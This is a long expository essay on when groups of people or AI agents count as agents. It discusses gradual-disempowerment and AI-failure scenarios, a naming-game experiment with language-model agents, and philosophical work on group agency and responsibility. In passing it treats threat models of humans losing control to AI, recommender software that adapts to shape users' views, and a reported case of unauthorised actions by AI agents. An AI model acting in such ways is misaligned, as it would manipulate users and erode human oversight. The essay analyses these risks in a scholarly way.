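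Soon afterwards Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and described Critch's story as similar in many ways. A reader who compared them noticed that Critch's presents the disaster as a failure to coordinate and Christiano's as a failure of alignment, and thought neither story would be plausible if either failure were much less severe. If so, both failures are causes, because intervening on either would change the outcome. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about which failure researchers can do more to prevent.

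### Incentives, selection and perceived norms

When Critch says companies that don't automate fall behind, he could mean that managers see their rivals gaining and decide to automate. He could also mean that companies that refuse go out of business. In the second case, the population changes because some companies disappear, even if no company changes its methods. A third possibility is that managers automate because they believe everyone else does, or that others expect it of them.

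We can't tell from the average which of these happened. Suppose that five of ten laboratories test for 12 weeks and five for 8, so the average is 10, and a year later it is 9.2. Each laboratory may have cut its tests by 0.8 weeks. Or two of the laboratories that tested for 12 weeks may have closed and two new ones that test for 8 may have opened, which gives (3 × 12 + 7 × 8)/10 = 9.2. A list of each laboratory's testing time in both years would distinguish these two cases. But if the laboratories did cut their tests, the list wouldn't show whether they were seeking profit or following what they took to be normal practice.

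Each mechanism calls for a different intervention:

| Mechanism | How it changes the population | Intervention that would reveal it | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Members act differently because a different action pays | Change the reward for an action, for example by repaying laboratories the profit they lose through full tests | Membership, and what members believe others do |
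| Selection | Members that act in a certain way leave, or multiply | Keep every member in the population, or decide by lottery who leaves | Rewards, and what members believe others do |
| Perceived norms | Members do what they believe others do or expect | Change the information that members receive about one another | Membership and rewards |

Among people, it is hard to change only selection or only incentives. A promise that no laboratory will close would stop selection, but it would also change the incentives of directors who heard of it, because they would have less to fear from losing customers. An experimenter with a population of AI agents can stop selection without changing incentives, by no longer deleting the unsuccessful ones and not telling any of the agents about the change.

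Perceived norms and incentives are also hard to separate when people benefit from doing what others do. A driver who learns that everyone has switched to the right-hand side will switch too, even if she has no interest in conforming. Researchers have to look at choices where matching others brings no reward to find out whether a norm has its own influence.

### Conventions without a leader

In the main experiment of the naming game that Ashery and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2025, no agent joined or left the population, so selection among members can't explain the result. Each population consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Paired agents each gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. The software shuffled the list of names for each agent every time, so that no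 name could win by being at the top.

No agent was in charge, and the agents were interchangeable at the start. Several names were about equally common at first, and then one took over. Populations of 200 agents agreed on a name in roughly as many rounds as populations of 24, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters of the alphabet.

Individual agents' choices show how feedback holds a convention in place. In a version of the game with only two names, an agent that matched its first partner used the same name again 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched names 97.3% of the time. Once nearly every agent uses one name, an agent that tries another will usually fail to match and then likely switch back.

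The experiment combines a perceived norm with an incentive, because each agent remembers what others have been choosing and earns points for matching. Ashery and colleagues cite other simulations suggesting that language models can reach a consensus without rewards, though only in groups of limited size. If that is right, the points may speed up agreement without being necessary for it.

Surprisingly, some names won much more often than others, whereas interchangeable names should each win about equally often. With the whole alphabet available, populations settled on A every time because agents overwhelmingly picked it at the start. But when the researchers offered only Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in thousands of first choices, yet the populations still favoured one of the two.

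The researchers traced how this happened in Llama-3.1. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time with no memory and 48.7% after one round, neither significantly different from half. After two rounds, the figure was 56.3%, averaged over the eight most likely histories. The model was responding differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents chose M, others more often earned points by choosing it, and M's lead grew.

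Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can emerge among agents that have no bias individually. They measured individual bias in agents with empty memories, and the conclusion is true of those agents. But how an agent responds to its history is also a property of that agent, and anyone could test it by giving a single agent an invented history. The population amplified an asymmetry in its members that a test of first choices doesn't detect, and it had no separate preference for M.

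The researchers' advice to test alignment in groups as well as in single agents is still sound. Five remembered rounds and ten names allow far too many possible histories to test them individually, but running a population shows which histories agents are likely to have.

They also measured how large a group of committed agents had to be to overturn a convention. The size needed ranged from 2% of the population for Llama-3, or one agent out of 48, to 67% for Llama-2, a majority. Overturning the name that tended to win from a fresh start took a larger group. Llama-3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on the weaker name abandoned it even without any committed agents.

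Laboratory experiments with people, by comparison, have supported a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models suggest between 10% and 40%. The results for language models give no reason to expect the same threshold in every population. The comparison between models is also imperfect because the Llama-3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five and belonged to a larger population. For the other models, a minority had 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller one might have won with more time.

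### Economies, cultures and states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends explanations of this kind to whole societies, and cites a later version of the production web as matching its own scenario. It argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. If AI took over most human roles, that reason would disappear, and people could permanently lose their influence over all three even if no AI system seized power.

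The economic argument is that companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers. In the milder outcome, people would remain rich through investments or state payments but would have less and less influence over what the economy produced. In the worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities would become unaffordable.

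States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the population risks losing their support. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and are less responsive to them. They expect a government that relied on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for policing, to have even less reason to give its citizens a say.

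Their account of culture relies on selection among ideas and practices. The spread of a harmful practice was limited because communities that it badly damaged tended to lose out to others, and the practice disappeared with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would remove this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became part of later models' training data, and users can now easily get unrelated models to imitate it.

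Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also put more strain on another. If the state distributes the profits of AI, for example, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs their taxes.

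This argument relies mainly on incentives, which are enforced by selection. Decision-makers face pressure to replace people with AI, and those who resist eventually lose their positions to those who don't. Perceived norms play a smaller part, for example when people try to reduce the stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI.

Some of the language in Kulveit and colleagues' paper suggests agency. They write that states might become "self-serving entities, optimizing for their own persistence and power", and view people as threats to manage, and that cultural practices can also be "self-serving". Elsewhere they say that disempowerment doesn't require any deliberate or agentic action by AI systems, only "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". This leaves open whether the institutions are agents.

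Descriptions of states as having goals can usually be replaced with descriptions of mechanisms such as incentives or selection. A state that "optimises for its own persistence" might be one whose officials have incentives to protect their own budgets. Or selection may explain the pattern, if governments that suppress dissent last longer than others. Neither explanation requires the state to want anything. Whether a state or a market would also pass a test of agency is a separate question.

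*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) later took up the scenario, classifying gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and that no single agent causes. It describes one pathway, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford basic necessities, and it recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. These measures would address the worse economic outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not the milder one, in which people have plenty of money and little influence.

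*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical. It examines the scenario alongside one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event makes it collapse. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But the process might interfere with the progress it depends on. People who lose their jobs may demand limits on AI while they can still vote, and companies may invest less if fewer customers can pay. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that countries that hold back will fall behind countries that don't, but that works only if at least one powerful country carries on.

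Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals someone set for it. If those systems also warned people truthfully about where the drift was leading, people would have a better chance of agreeing to stop it. The paper gives reasons why agreement would be difficult, but it doesn't show that people would fail to reach it.

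The claim about states may be the easiest to check against history, because researchers can observe a government's main source of income, which is a group-level variable. An oil discovery can change that source suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how officials regard citizens. But oil money also pays for police and attracts foreign support, so it affects citizens' influence in ways other than through taxation. An oil discovery therefore doesn't count as an intervention on a government's dependence on its taxpayers.

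## What makes a group an agent

A state whose officials all protect their own budgets may behave as if it wanted to survive. To decide whether it really wants anything, we need a definition of an agent that doesn't require a brain. Under one possible definition, a system is an agent if people can predict its behavior by treating it as one. Under another, a system is an agent if it would change its behavior if its actions had different effects.

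### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the predictive definition, under which an agent is anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the "intentional stance". Taking this stance towards a system means supposing that it has beliefs and goals, and working out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) points out that a volcano is not an agent, because physical laws explain its behaviour better than attributing goals to it does.

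List thinks many organised groups qualify as agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by assuming it maximises profit, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as rational players in a game. He suggests a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because attributing a common goal to them would explain nothing. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about what it should do, as long as an observer still needs to mention the group's goal to explain its overall behaviour.

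List also denies that workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, are group agents. They may share an intention and achieve something together, but he thinks only the individuals are agents. It isn't clear that Dennett's test supports him here. An employer might predict the strikers very well by treating them as a single opponent who wants higher pay and will go back to work once they get it. List could answer that the employer would do just as well by knowing what each worker wants, but a sceptic could say the same about a firm and its managers.

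So the stance has to be judged against simpler explanations. Simple copying accounts for much of what the wiki agents did, so attributing a goal to the group would be worthwhile only if it also predicted something that copying doesn't, such as the agents abandoning a term together once it stopped serving a common plan.

A system can also do the right thing by luck. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Anyone who predicts that the rock will do whatever stops the water will be right every time. They use this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' formal version of the stance, which counts a system as an agent if an observer can shorten the description of its behaviour by stating its goal. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple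 agents, because nobody can shorten the description of a single yes-or-no choice.

### Agents as systems that adapt

If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it was and the water would flow past it. A firm would react to a comparable change. Suppose each item costs a firm 4 to make, and the firm sells 100 − 5p items at price p. Its profit is (p − 4)(100 − 5p), which is highest at a price of 12. If customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that the firm sells 100 − 10p items, the best price falls to 7. A firm that learns of the change and moves from 12 to 7 is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. A vending machine that keeps charging 12 is not, even if 12 was the best price for the original customers.

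To test for this kind of adaptation, Kenton and colleagues add a second set of variables to a structural causal model. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that determines the ordinary variable from its direct causes. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with some ice on the floor and cheese at one end:

| Ordinary variable | What its mechanism variable stands for |
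|---|---|
| Whether the mouse tries to go left or right | The mouse's rule for choosing |
| Where the mouse ends up | The chance that it goes where it tried to go and doesn't slip the other way (75%) |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | The chance that the cheese is on the right (90%) |

A mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right and 0.3 if it tries to go left, so it does best to try to go right.

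If an experimenter moves the mouse to the left after it has chosen, they intervene on an ordinary variable, the mouse's position. The mouse can't adapt, because it has already chosen. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter has to change how things work in every run and give the mouse time to learn about the change. For example, they could swap the two probabilities, so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will then learn to go left. The mouse will also change its rule if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

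The experimenter changes each mechanism in turn while holding the others fixed, and records which other rules change in response. In this example, only the mouse's rule changes. The chance of slipping on the ice stays the same when the cheese moves, so slipping is not a decision.

Two further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. In the first, the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter restores the original game but moves the mouse at random, whatever it tries to do. If the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese usually is, its earlier adaptation depended on its choice having an effect. If the mouse's rule for choosing where to go still changed with the cheese's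 usual location, it would be following the cheese for some other reason, and Kenton and colleagues would not count it as a decision aimed at the cheese.

The procedure provably identifies the decisions, the goals and which decisions belong to which agent, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose what is best for them, and must not switch between equally good options for no reason. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in a way that the agents can respond to. These conditions rarely hold for firms or mice. A failure to adapt is therefore hard to interpret, because a firm that leaves its price at 12 may not want profit, or may not have noticed that its customers changed.

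### Where the system ends and how long it has

Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together form an agent.

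In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He writes that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions, since it has a temperature reading, a setting and a switch. He reaches a different verdict from Kenton and colleagues because his definition requires the thermostat only to respond to the temperature, while theirs requires its way of responding to change when the effects of responding change.

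Some AI systems qualify as agents and others don't. Engineers who use reinforcement learning train a policy by rewarding good results, and often leave it fixed afterwards. The fixed policy won't adapt to a world in which its actions have new effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy for that world. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as the agent. Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can react to what they read without further training. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, an agent that failed to match its partner nearly always switched names. This was a change of policy if "policy" means what the agent does in a single round, but not if it means the agent's whole rule for choosing a name based on the rounds it remembers, which never changed.

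Where one draws a system's boundary can matter for safety. A company might worry that its recommendation software will push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. One proposal is to reward the software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that changing users' opinions doesn't increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail. If engineers built the model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would show up in the data, then in the model, and then in what the software recommends. Together, the software and its supply of data would adapt to their own influence on people, which a diagram of the software alone doesn't show.

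The same difficulty affects firms. If one manager sets the price, it moves from 12 to 7 because she adapts, so she seems to pass the test for agency as well as the firm does. Replacing her with someone who knew nothing of the trade could help to decide between them. If the price still adapted because the sales staff and accountants supplied the right figures, the ability to adapt would belong more to the organisation than to the manager.

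A market adapts too, but that doesn't make it a single agent. In the earlier game, both laboratories cut their tests, although both would have earned more if neither had. If a regulator imposed a fine of 15 on any laboratory that cut its tests, both would test fully. Their joint behaviour would have changed because its consequences did, which seems to satisfy the short version of Kenton and colleagues' definition. But each laboratory is responding to its own profit, so Kenton and colleagues' full procedure would identify two agents with different goals. A single agent that wanted the highest joint profit would have chosen full tests without a fine.

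Natural selection shows that whether a group adapts depends heavily on the time allowed. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the trees in England's industrial areas, which made pale peppered moths easier for birds to spot, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner in the twentieth century, pale moths became the majority again. No adult moth changed colour, but the mix of colours in the population changed when the effect of colour on survival did. If birds had stopped eating moths, the mix would presumably have stopped changing with the soot.

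The moths therefore fail the test over one summer but seem to pass it over many decades, with survival and reproduction as the apparent goal. Slowness alone is no reason to exclude them, because the mouse also learns from repeated trials. Those who find it absurd to call natural selection an agent could also require that an agent be able to adapt to information about a change before the change harms it. This would exclude a population of moths but not a firm that reads a market survey.

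### Trivial goals and chosen frames

We can't define an agent simply as a system that maximises some utility, because every system does. If the utility is 1 whatever happens, a rock maximises it, and so does a thermostat or a market. Every system also maximises a utility that is 1 for whatever that system actually does and 0 for anything else.

A constant utility doesn't meet Dennett's standard, since it can't be used to predict what a system will do. It doesn't help a system pass Kenton and colleagues' test either. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes never has a reason to change its policy, so the experimenter will find no goal to which it adapts.

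Goals tailored to the evidence are harder to exclude. After watching how a market responded to ten interventions, an analyst could write down a goal that rewards exactly those ten responses. That goal would fit as perfectly as the "mood of the market" did, and be just as uninformative. The analyst should instead state the goal in advance and use it to predict the response to an eleventh intervention of a different kind.

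Even with a sensible goal, whether the thermostat counted as an agent depended on where its boundary was drawn. David Abel and colleagues generalised this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. Someone has to choose where the system ends, which of its outputs are its own actions, and what counts as a goal or as adapting. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard went further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They examined attempts to detect goals in a system's behaviour and in its internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

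Whether a group is an agent depends on the frame, but an answer can still be wrong within that frame. The same is true of speed. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and someone who chooses the platform as the frame can still be wrong about how fast she is going. Likewise, once people have agreed on a boundary, a goal, a set of interventions and a period, they can find out by experiment whether the policy changes. They can't just say that a swarm or a market "is an agent" without stating any of these.

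The choice of frame also matters less when an agency claim has a practical purpose. An operator who plans to edit a wiki page needs to know whether the agents that use it will work around the edit, and how soon. This need sets the boundary around those agents and the period at perhaps a few hours. The operator can then ignore whether the company that trained them would eventually release a different model.

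### The discursive dilemma

Neither test explains how people with different opinions can act as one agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit tried to explain this in *Group Agency* (2011), starting from a problem about voting. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

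| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority opinions are not. A court that adopted them would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

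One might hope to solve the problem with a different voting rule, such as requiring unanimity or letting a single vote suffice. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule will do if it meets four conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives every member's opinion the same weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.
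- It gives the group a consistent and complete set of opinions, so that the group either accepts or denies each proposition and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The example of the three judges shows why. If a rule meets the middle two conditions, the court's opinion on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the defendant broke its terms, one accepts both claims, and one denies that there was a contract.

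Suppose the rule makes the court accept whatever exactly two judges accept. The court then accepts the contract and the breach, so it must also accept both together. Only one judge accepts both together, so the rule must make the court accept whatever exactly one judge accepts. But exactly one judge denies the contract, so the court both accepts and denies it.

Suppose instead that the court doesn't accept what exactly two judges accept. It must then deny that there was a contract, which only one judge denies. So the rule again makes the court accept whatever exactly one judge accepts, including the claim that there was a contract and the defendant broke it. The court therefore contradicts itself in both possible cases.

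A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give up one of the conditions. Many would give up the requirement to treat every question separately and in the same way. The judges could vote only on the contract and the breach, and let the verdict follow from those two votes. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three members think the defendant is not liable.

Under this procedure, the judges' individual verdicts don't determine the court's verdict. Suppose Judge 3 changes her mind about the breach and answers no to both questions. The judges' individual verdicts are still yes, no and no, but the court now rejects the claim that the defendant broke the contract, so it finds the defendant not liable. The court's decision still supervenes on its members' views on all the questions taken together.

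List and Pettit infer that a rational group has to develop "a mind of its own". They think this need is greater when a group makes connected decisions over time. Suppose a laboratory's board votes in January that its rivals are close to a release, and votes in February to shorten its tests whenever rivals are that close. In March it has to decide whether to shorten the tests. If the three directors are divided as the judges were, two of them oppose shortening the tests, but the board can't agree with them without reversing an earlier vote.

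The argument shows that a group's official position can differ from what most of its members think. It doesn't show that the group has much of a mind, because a pocket calculator could apply the rule "liable if contract and breach". Members can also defeat the procedure by voting tactically. If Judge 2 wants the defendant to go free, she can pretend to doubt the contract. The court then rejects the contract by two votes to one and finds the defendant not liable, which is the verdict most of the judges wanted. When members do this, an observer may be able to predict the group's verdict from its members' preferred verdicts after all.

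Having consistent opinions is also different from adapting to consequences. List names courts among his examples of group agents. But a court that decided strictly on the law, regardless of the effects of its rulings, would do poorly on Kenton and colleagues' test unless upholding the law counted as one of those effects.

### From a procedure to a group agent

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency that help to separate a group agent from a mere collection of people. The group must pursue its purposes in ways that suit the circumstances (purposive flexibility), and its members must acquiesce in what it does. They must authorise a voice to speak for the group, and they must construct that voice, which the discursive dilemma makes difficult. The group must also be able to make commitments that others can hold it to.

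A laboratory's board could have all five. The wiki agents had the first two, since they adjusted what they wrote to what was on the page and went along with one another, but it isn't clear that they had any of the others. Nobody has reported that they authorised a page or an agent to speak for them. A market has no authorised representative either, so nobody can make a contract with it or accuse it of breaking a promise.

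Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group could acquire these features. On Pettit's account, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason together. But it is hard to see how a collective could undertake anything unless it was already an agent. A natural reply is that the individuals can do the undertaking. Each of three directors can agree to be bound by the board's votes if the other two agree, and once all three have agreed, there is a board. That would make the group's agency depend on individual agreements from the start, which List and Pettit accept.

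List argues that group agents are not fictions. His first premise is that we can't make sense of how certain organised groups behave without ascribing agency to them. His second is that if we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it has the property. The reason is provisional because a better theory might do without the property. He compares agency with gravity and electromagnetic fields, which physicists accept because their explanations require them.

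The comparison works only if agency is indispensable. Physicists have no other way to explain falling bodies, but someone with enough time could often replace "the firm raised its price to increase profit" with an account of who reported what to whom. List could reply, as he and Menzies did about causes, that such an account leaves out what made the difference. That reply works only if other people in the same firm would have chosen the same price.

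### Analyses without group agents

The traditional alternative is to treat talk of group agents as figurative. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. List grants that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for deciding anything. The court is a harder case for his view, because it can hold the defendant liable even when most of its members think the defendant is not liable.

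Kirk Ludwig gives a more careful analysis in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016). The sentence "They lifted a piano" can mean that each of them lifted one, or that they lifted one together. Ludwig holds that the joint reading means there was a single event of lifting to which each of them, and nobody else, contributed as an agent. His analysis doesn't include the group as a further agent. He later extended the approach to institutions, whose members can act on others' behalf because people accept them in that role. A clerk who reads out a court's verdict speaks for the court in this sense, even if she disagrees with the verdict.

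Ludwig's analysis fits many of the sentences that cause trouble. "A swarm of agents attacked a company" could be true because each agent contributed to one attack, with no further agent needed. But the analysis concerns what people mean, so it can't settle whether the swarm would have regrouped if the company had blocked its first route. A group might adapt as a unit even if everyone described it only in Ludwig's individualist terms.

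Another objection concerns intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reviews a dispute between Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision-making rules turn its employees' separate intentions into a corporate decision. Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. He later added that only individuals have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist, so we can ascribe intentions to a corporation only "as if" it had them.

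If intentions require consciousness, Velasquez may well be right about corporations. But it is uncertain whether AI agents are conscious, so somebody who uses his argument to deny that a swarm is an agent may also have to deny that each program in it is one. The definitions of Dennett and of Kenton and colleagues don't require consciousness, since a system can be predictable or adaptive without it. They therefore describe something less than what Velasquez means by intention.

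Spiegel (2026) makes the most direct recent challenge to List and Pettit, arguing in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* that they have not shown that group agents exist. She prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys coordinate their positions, but each tries to seize the prey for itself. Tomasello holds that early humans learned to pursue a common goal with a partner, and much later learned to follow the norms of large groups of strangers. Spiegel thinks this account explains group behaviour by how individuals synchronise their intentions, without adding a group agent.

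Spiegel replies to three arguments she finds in *Group Agency*. One is that describing a group as a single agent is simpler. She answers that the convenience of a description is no evidence that the thing it describes exists. She notes that the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than those of statistical mechanics, but physicists can derive the thermodynamic laws from what the particles do.

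She objects to the argument from the discursive dilemma on the grounds that List and Pettit introduce a group mind only to rescue a failed vote. One could instead say that the members failed to form a group opinion, or look for weaker conditions that allow one. In practice, members often accept the result. She also thinks it doesn't help to say that the group's opinions supervene on the members' opinions, because this presupposes that there are group opinions.

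The remaining argument is that people must treat groups as agents to hold them responsible. Spiegel discusses the roughly five-billion-dollar penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook for privacy violations, above all in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. She argues that uninvolved employees may have lost their jobs and uninvolved investors their money because of the penalty, while nobody examined what particular people had done. She would rather have organisations name in advance the people who will answer for particular failures.

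Spiegel makes a good case against the existence claim. The discursive dilemma doesn't require anything to exist besides the judges, their opinions and the procedure they follow. But her comparison with thermodynamics doesn't count against the agency claim. Physicists who derive a gas's temperature from the motion of its particles don't conclude that the gas has no temperature. Likewise, someone who traced every step by which a firm's staff changed its price would explain how the firm adapts, without showing that it fails to.

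### Responsibility for corporations and AI systems

Responsibility requires more than agency. A mouse can be an agent, but few people would hold it responsible for what it does. In *Group Responsibility*, List sets three conditions for being a responsible agent. The agent must be a moral agent, able to judge what it ought to do and be guided by that judgement. It must have the information needed for such judgements, or reasonable access to it. It must also have enough freedom and control over its choices.

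List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was extremely careless about safety at every level, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and it would close if the company itself could be responsible.

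He warns that this doesn't prove the company can be held responsible. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when pedestrians converge in a way no one could have foreseen and some get hurt. To hold the ferry company responsible, one has to show that it met the three conditions, which is more plausible for an organisation whose management could discuss safety and stop a ship from sailing.

List and Pettit also have a practical answer to Spiegel, who quotes it. If the authorities punish only the people who acted for a group, they miss a chance to make its other members challenge those people and reform the organisation. Whether fining firms or punishing managers works better is an empirical question. We can expect a fine to change what a firm does only if the firm adapts to consequences, as in the example of the firm that lowered its price. Someone who thinks fines work on firms is therefore relying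 on something close to Kenton and colleagues' definition, even if they deny that firms have minds.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that corporations and AI systems pose the same problem because both can pursue goals and make important decisions without being human. He suggests that we can regard a group agent as a special case of artificial intelligence, made of people instead of circuits. If corporations can be responsible under certain conditions, AI systems might be too, and they might also hold limited rights, as companies do. He thinks a conscious AI system might have a claim to stronger moral status, but regards this as very hypothetical.

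He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has agreed to accept liability. The second condition is much easier to check. A hospital can sign a contract to pay for a diagnostic system's mistakes, but there is no accepted way to show that the system makes moral judgements and follows them.

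Legal responsibility doesn't depend on settling the question of moral agency. As Fourie explains, a legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, and a legal agent can also change those rights and duties by acting. A newborn child is a legal person but can't sign a contract, while a company can, whether or not it has a mind. Fourie considers it controversial to extend legal agency to an individual AI system, but notes that nobody had ascribed the unauthorised actions reported by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to any particular agent, whether a company or a developer.

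A swarm of AI agents would be harder to hold legally responsible than a company. A company has assets that a court can seize and officers who must respond to the court. Agents that meet on a public wiki page have neither, and the group's members may all be different the next day. If a court fined the group, it could collect only from the people or companies that ran the agents.

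## A formal test for collective agents

Kenton and colleagues' experiments can show that two competing laboratories are two agents, but they can't show when several agents together amount to one. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks what distinguishes a real "superagent" from a set of agents that merely spend time together. He has no satisfactory answer, but he suggests asking whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

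In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues formalize that suggestion. They start with a causal model that represents each member of the group as a separate agent, then write a simpler model that replaces the group with one agent. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one. Its members don't need a leader, or even a common goal. An improvising jazz band or a market might qualify.

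### Goals and rationality

Both models pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, as in Kenton and colleagues' mouse example. If S is a decision, its mechanism S̃ is the policy that produces it. The settings of all the other mechanisms make up the policy's context, c̃.

A rationality relation R lists the policies that an agent with a certain goal might adopt in each context. It has to allow at least one policy in every context. The relation that Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use is best response:

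s̃ ∈ R(c̃) exactly when s̃ maximises E[U(V)] in context c̃

Here V stands for the ordinary variables, U for the agent's utility and E for the average over chance events. A system is an agent, relative to R and U, if it adopts a policy that the relation R allows in every context. For the profit-seeking firm, R allowed only a price of 12 at first, and only 7 after its customers became more sensitive to price.

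In Kenton and colleagues' graphs, utilities are variables like any other. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat a utility as a function of the variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities are logically linked, so no one could intervene on one without changing the other.

Even a vending machine that always charges 12 is an agent by this definition if its utility is constant. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts, c̃ and c̃′:

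P(S | what S depends on) in c̃ ≠ P(S | what S depends on) in c̃′

This excludes the vending machine but still allows some empty claims. A firm might raise its price whenever customers become more sensitive to price, and lose money every time. If the firm is assigned a constant utility, every price is a best response. Its price also changes with the context, so it counts as a non-trivial agent even though the goal doesn't explain its pricing. A researcher who has shown that a system adapts therefore still has to check that the stated goal predicts how it adapts.

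### One agent in place of many

When several agents interact, each one's best policy can depend on the others'. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook game in which two people choose between the opera and a football match. One gets 2 if they both go to the opera and 1 if they both go to the football, and the other gets the reverse. Both get nothing if they go to different places. A solution of the model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has three: both people go to the opera, both go to the football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability two-thirds.

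The simpler model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if

{P(τ(V)) in each solution under ỹ} = {P(V*) in each solution under ω(ỹ)}

for every intervention ỹ on the members' mechanisms that ω translates, and also when nobody intervenes. V* stands for the simpler model's ordinary variables, and τ and ω translate states and interventions, as in causal abstraction generally. Each side is now a set of probability distributions. The two models have to agree on everything that could happen in equilibrium, so a simpler model fails if it leaves out one of the possibilities.

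Each group-level variable has its own block of member-level variables, as in a constructive abstraction, and the group-level model can omit any member-level variables outside these blocks. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the group-level mechanisms corresponds to at least one setting of the member-level mechanisms. Otherwise, the group-level model could make predictions about changes that nobody could bring about in the group.

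### An actor and its critic

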